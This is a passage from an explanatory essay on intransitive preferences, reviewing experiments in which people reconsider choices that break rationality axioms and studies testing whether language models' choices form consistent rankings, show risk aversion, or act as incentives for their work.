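Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, but it tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They left out transitivity because too few people had asked for its opposite and then broken it. In the new experiment, 78% asked for the axiom and 51% asked for its opposite, which suggests that many of them weren't reading closely. People who broke the axiom after asking for it removed 21% of their violations on average, while those who broke its opposite after asking for it removed 7%. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures are lower than the 71% and 17% that the same calculation gives for the original laboratory data.

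The result for transitivity therefore still rests on 41 violations from one laboratory. Some of these may have been easy to regret because, according to Bayle and colleagues, one gamble in two of the three transitivity tests was clearly better on average and less risky, so a violation was probably a lapse of attention. People who take back such lapses might still stand by the cycles that Butler and Pogrebna's gambles tend to produce.

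### Gambles that give a reason for a cycle

Critics also thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms seem too appealing. A sensible rule may look more attractive next to an absurd one, and nothing in the experiment suggested why anyone might want to break the axioms. Only people who had chosen to follow an axiom could revise their violations of it, so the results left out those who had rejected it.

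Herweg and colleagues changed all of this in an experiment at the University of Bonn. They dropped the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They also used gambles that someone who dislikes regret might have reason to choose in a cycle. One set offered these prizes, depending on a random number from 1 to 100:

| Gamble | 1–40 | 41–70 | 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €24 | €5 | €5 |
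| Q | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| R | €9 | €9 | €9 |

What each gamble pays depends on the same number, so a person can see what she might miss. She might take Q over P because she would hate to get €5 when she could have had €14. She might take R over Q to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and P over R to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. In an earlier experiment with half these amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 people made this cycle of choices. Two of the three choices would be mistakes for someone who wanted only the highest average, because she would rank the gambles P, Q, R, but all three may be right for someone who also wants to avoid regret.

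After choosing, participants reviewed all their choices related to each axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant ended up asking for the assistant and choosing gambles that satisfied the axiom. They called it intentional if she ended up declining the assistant and still violating the axiom.

In the main experiment, 68% of the 237 participants asked for the transitivity assistant at the start, and 67 people went on to break transitivity at least once. Thirty of them did so intentionally and 11 by mistake. The other 26 did something harder to interpret, such as removing the cycle but still declining the assistant. Only three of the 170 people who had not broken transitivity did so after reviewing their choices.

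Some of the 30 may not have rejected transitivity. The group would include anyone who declined the assistant at the start, chose in a cycle and then changed nothing, even if she only wanted to make her own choices and clicked through the last stage. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a person who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has little reason to ask for it. By contrast, a person counted as having made a mistake only if she went back and changed a gamble.

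If we leave out everyone who declined the assistant at the start, the intentional share of the clear cases falls from 73% to a little under half. The people still in the intentional group had asked for transitivity, seen that their choices broke it and withdrawn their request. Tiredness doesn't explain this well, because leaving everything alone would have been easier. Only about 20 people remain in this comparison, but the intentional share is still far above the 5% of violations in which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants gave up transitivity.

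Regret probably doesn't account for the difference. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 students the same gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each gamble's prizes and chances without showing what the other gamble would have paid. Even so, 45% of them broke transitivity, and 83% of the clear violations were intentional. The absence of absurd rules or seeing all the relevant choices at once may have mattered more. The gambles may also have made cycles look less careless.

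The Bonn experiment also tested other axioms. Most of the clear violations of branch independence and of a differently defined consistency axiom were intentional, while violations of dominance were split about evenly between mistakes and intentional choices.

### Offering to rank the options

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, let people reconsider their choices without asking them to endorse any axiom. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement and to choose between pairs of plans that would give them different amounts to spend each year. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers told her they couldn't work out how to rank the options. They invited her to number the options from best to worst, or to tick a box saying she didn't want to rank them.

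Of the 596 students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the exercise. Over both sessions, these students were invited 591 times to rank the options in a cycle, and they accepted 73% of the time. When they refused, 46% of the time they said they didn't know what they preferred, 15% that the options were equally good, and 14% that ranking them was too hard. None of the ready-made answers let students say that they really did prefer the options in a circle. They could have written this in, but only 6% of the refusals came with a written answer, and most of those were complaints about tiredness or difficulty.

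Before making their choices, the students read about a game-show winner named Ian Trantivi, who has a cyclic preference among three piles of prizes. He prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. About 54% said they could imagine feeling like Ian about some choices. These students were hardly more likely than the rest to choose in cycles themselves (the correlation was 0.07).

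Ranking the options reduced the students' cycles only temporarily. The average number of cycles per student, out of a possible three, fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session. It was 0.8 at the start of the second session and fell to 0.2 by the end. A bad shortcut for comparing options could produce this pattern, because ranking one set of options needn't change how someone compares the next set. A genuinely cyclic preference could also produce it, if the student puts that preference aside whenever somebody asks her for a ranking.

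Benjamin and colleagues also tested six other axioms, each of which requires the same choice when the same problem appears in two forms. Students violated these in 22% of possible cases at first and 8% by the end, but violations of one axiom stayed at about 14%. Under that axiom, a student's choice between two later investments shouldn't depend on whether the student turned down a safe plan to reach that choice. Some students may care about what they gave up, as Broome's Maurice does, although those who changed their choices were about as likely to become more cautious as less.

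### What a revision can show

An experimenter who points out a conflict may seem to be asking for a correction. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by letting people resolve the conflict in either direction, or not at all. They also used opposite rules to measure how readily people would change their choices to fit a rule with nothing to recommend it. In the laboratory, nobody kept the opposite of transitivity and changed their gambles to match. But in an online test of independence with 500 people, participants changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. At least in that setting, changing a choice to fit a rule was poor evidence that the original choice had been a mistake.

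As a different safeguard, Benjamin and colleagues invited students to reconsider some choices that already agreed with an axiom. Students changed these 2% of the time, compared with 46% for choices that conflicted with one. This check covered the six axioms other than transitivity. Students whose choices were already transitive weren't invited to rank the options, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have rearranged them anyway. Revising by ranking also guarantees a transitive result, even if the student's choices would have stayed intransitive had she gone back over the pairs.

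Herweg and colleagues used more neutral wording than Nielsen and Rehbeck. They told people which gamble the assistant would have chosen, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck had told people that their choices were inconsistent with the rule. With either wording, someone may still feel foolish when she sees her own cycle laid out, and remove it for that reason.

An abstract rule may also sound right because people think of easy cases. Herweg and colleagues explained transitivity with an ice cream example, in which you like yogurt better than pistachio and pistachio better than cherry, so the assistant will pick yogurt over cherry. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't remind them of choices like Fred's lunch, where price matters as well as taste. The philosophical argument for keeping a cycle depends on choices like Fred's, and none of the three experiments presented that argument to participants.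 Humphrey and Kruse came closer by discussing the gambles at hand, but they were studying independence.

People can also ask for a rule without seeing how it will leave them worse off. Suppose the rule-follower wants only money and lets transitivity decide its third choice. It has chosen X over Y and Y over Z, so under the rule it must now take X over Z. Its choices form a ranking, but it loses £1.33 on average because choosing Z over X would have been correct. Its mistake was choosing Y over Z, which the rule left in place. Someone who wants to be transitive wants some ranking, but an observer can't tell which one from that wish alone. The particular choice the person reverses might reveal it, but Nielsen and Rehbeck left the analysis of how people changed their gambles to later work, because they had picked the gambles to provoke violations.

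Some revisions may settle a choice the person had never really made. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that the gambles that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. That sounds more like using a rule to break a tie than correcting an error. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were also more inclined to follow the rule. They changed their gambles about twice as often as they gave up independence, while those who scored above average did the two about equally often.

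Choices that people keep are just as hard to interpret. In another version of the laboratory experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck charged participants $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule. These participants asked for more rules and so had more conflicts to review. The share of conflicts they left alone rose from 33% the first time they reviewed an axiom to 65% the last time, though their values presumably didn't change that much within an hour.

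Even a sincere revision may not correct a mistake. When students in the Cornell experiment revised choices that broke one of the other axioms, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count the second answer as support for the axiom too because, they argue, thinking had helped the students understand their preferences. Taken literally, though, that answer means the students' aims had changed, so their original choices may have served their earlier aims well.

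One test is whether people revise towards the same preferences on different occasions. Among the students who returned, 68% of choices matched across the two sessions before any revision, and 72% matched afterwards. The increase is too large to be chance, so the revisions brought out something that lasted for a few weeks. But these figures cover all the choices in the experiment, not just those that had formed cycles, and more than a quarter still didn't match after revision.

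## Intransitive choices in language models

Experimenters who repeat a question to a person have to hide the repetition, as Tversky did. Language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next. Nothing carries over between separate conversations with a model, so researchers can give it the same choice thousands of times without hiding the repetition. Its answers still vary because it usually picks its words partly at random, so researchers again have to separate cycles from noise.

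### Fewer cycles in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave forced choices to 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two events, A and B, and the model had to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

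Swapping the order of the options matters because some models tend to give the same letter when they have no strong preference. GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. If the researcher listed X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, a model that always answered A would seem to choose in a cycle. Averaging over both orders turns its answers into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference.

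They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. In this kind of function, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing X over Y is then

P(X, Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as X pulls ahead.

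These functions predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that a model's choices among them would form a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

The choice of outcomes may partly explain why cycles were so rare. A random set of three might contain a kayak, an asteroid strike and a fall in poverty, which are easy to rank. Philosophers and psychologists who want to produce cycles use options that are similar or good in different ways, like Fred's lunches. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier.

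Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad ending 0, a starting point that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 0.7, by the same calculation as in the penicillin case. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work.

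This is some evidence that larger models rank outcomes partly by what they usually lead to, as an agent with instrumental values would. But an "ending" in this test is only the point where the scenario stops. A model could value an ending for what it would bring, as most people value a promotion, so the test can't show whether a model values any ending for its own sake.

### A test for one noisy ranking

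Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single ranking with random noise doesn't explain models' choices. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four tasks of 50 items each.

| Items | Question | Is there a true answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Which is funnier? | No |
| People in the path of a self-driving car | Which one should the car sacrifice? | No |
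| US cities | Which has the larger population? | Yes |
| Radioactive isotopes | Which has the longer half-life? | Yes |

Every pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and the researchers labeled the options with random letters.

If each item has a fixed value, and the same kind of noise affects every item, a model's choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues tested this in four steps:

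1. Rank the items by how often the model chose each of them over the others.
2. For every three items, in that order, measure how far P(X, Z) falls short of the larger of P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z), and average these shortfalls.
3. Find the rule that best predicts the model's choices from the items' win rates, on the condition that a bigger lead never makes an item less likely to win.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from that rule to see how large a shortfall noise alone would produce.

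They also ran the test separately for each order and version of the instructions, in case combining them had caused the shortfall. In all 27 combinations of model and task that they list, the shortfall was still significantly larger than noise would produce. The excess over noise varied widely. It was typically about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but about 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which hardly matters even if it is statistically significant.

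Failing the test doesn't rule out a utility function like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their function allows the utilities of some outcomes to vary more than others. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for X and Y but 3 for Z. By the formula above, the model chooses X over Y 92% of the time, Y over Z 63% of the time, and X over Z 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 92%, so the model fails the test even though it has a single ranking. The test also uses win rates in place of the items' hidden values, an approximation that works best when those values are close together.

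Unequal noise can't explain a majority cycle, because under this formula the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

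### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent orderings, like the dissertation adviser whose ranking of meeting places depended on where she had been teaching. They fitted a mixture of up to five orderings to the answers. For each answer, the model uses ordering k with probability π_k. It then picks at random with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule, using the value θ_k that this ordering gives each item:

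P(X, Y) = Σ π_k × (α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(θ_k(Y) − θ_k(X))))

They offer this as a description of the model's choices and make no claim about what happens inside it.

The measure used to count the orderings equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For comparison, it was 2.57 for people who had taken part in the Moral Machine, the online experiment that supplied the dilemmas, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common ordering ranked children and pregnant women above executives and criminals, while the next ranked doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. These orderings may simply belong to different people. Among the models, the count on this task ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, whose single ordering resembled the most common human one, to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

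Extra orderings always help fit data the researchers already have, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions. They set aside a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest, and used it to predict the model's choices on that fifth. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as versions with one ordering. It helped most with moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations. Yet the fitted mixture had more than one ordering of the jokes for five of the seven models, so some of those extra orderings may not mean much.

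There are other reasons for caution. Four of the 28 fits failed checks that the estimation had stabilized. On artificial data, the method did well with up to four orderings but worse with five, and the highest counts are close to five. In eight of the 28 fits, a single ordering had all the weight, although the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking in those cases too. Something other than switching must explain that discrepancy, possibly unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors correlated across items.

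### Cycles about matters of fact

Inconsistent choices need not come from conflicting values, and tasks with correct answers show this most clearly. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, which together had 41% of the weight, placed it third, nearly level with New York. The main ordering placed it 41st out of 50. Sets of three cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.

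The question has a right answer, and the model sometimes gets it wrong. This could happen even if the model's only aim were to answer correctly, so it would be strange to conclude that it has conflicting values about Denver.

The number of orderings doesn't separate errors from values either. Qwen 2.5 14B needed more orderings for half-lives (4.48) than for moral dilemmas (2.81, though that was one of the four poor fits). Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra orderings to plural values on the moral dilemmas and to confusion on the factual questions. That may be right, but they base the distinction on the questions' subject matter, since the choices alone don't reveal it. Confusion could also affect the moral answers. For example, a model that sometimes named the person to save instead of the person to sacrifice would appear to switch between two opposite moral codes.

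Answers that fit a single ordering don't prove that a model knows the subject. One ordering was enough to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives, but Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge may settle on a single uninformative ranking. Such a model resembles the agent that mistook prizes for debts, which chose consistently because it got every choice wrong.

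### Consistent choices among investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. They tested transitivity with chains of three portfolios. If a model chose A over B and B over C, it should also choose A over C, and if it chose C over B and B over A, it should choose C over A. The transitivity score is the share of these chains in which the third choice was consistent with the first two, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.5.

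Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored 1.000, and seven scored between 0.957 and 0.994. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, which Buchanan and Foster overlook when they describe the scores as ranging from 0.957 to 1.000.

When the two portfolios were identical, several models almost always chose the same letter. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders and removed the effect of position before scoring transitivity. Someone who asks a model only once doesn't get this correction, so the order may decide the answer when the options are nearly equal.

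The models also broke the condition that adding a third option, worse than the other two, shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122 out of 1 on this test, the score a comparison gets when the odds change by a factor of about 15. The order of a model's preferences was therefore more stable than their strength.

Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, by fitting the utility function

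V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With its estimated β of 0.003, Qwen 3 14B should take the second. Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.011, should take the first. Both models scored above 0.98 for transitivity.

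Neither model is likely to want money for its own sake. The question refers to "your annual financial portfolio", but a language model has no portfolio. Each model may be answering as it thinks a sensible investor would, and its choices would be transitive if its idea of a sensible investor were stable. Buchanan and Foster also gave a model a chosen level of risk aversion through further training. That doesn't settle whether the preference is terminal, since people's values have causes too.

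### Preferences that didn't work as incentives

An agent that wants an outcome should work harder for it if it believes the work will help. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first asked the models to choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries or adopting different policies. A utility function fitted to each model's choices predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The choices also passed checks for transitivity.

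The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in matched pairs, one offering an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

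The researchers also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected the writing. The table leaves out ties.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at it | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

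The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and offering a preferred outcome clearly helped in none of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort clearly helped in 25 of them, so the models could write better essays and the judges could recognize better essays. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably help, nor did letting the models reason before writing.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor's promise. In Yudkowsky's decision system, effort is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of an outcome the agent wants, so a brother who thinks the penicillin is fake has no reason to give it to his sister. A plea for effort can work even if a model doesn't believe the promise. Promises of harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, which suggests that the models took some account of them. But training to avoid harmful requests could have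 the same effect, whether or not a model expected the sponsor to keep the promise.

The results also may not extend to other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. Mazeika and colleagues had found that when their largest models could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still only answering a question about preferences, and doesn't require the model to act.

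The models in the writing experiment ranked outcomes consistently but wrote no better when offered outcomes they ranked highly, so transitive answers don't establish that a model has a terminal value. Intransitive answers don't rule one out either, because a model that always aimed to name the larger city could still choose in a cycle if it was confused about Denver's size.
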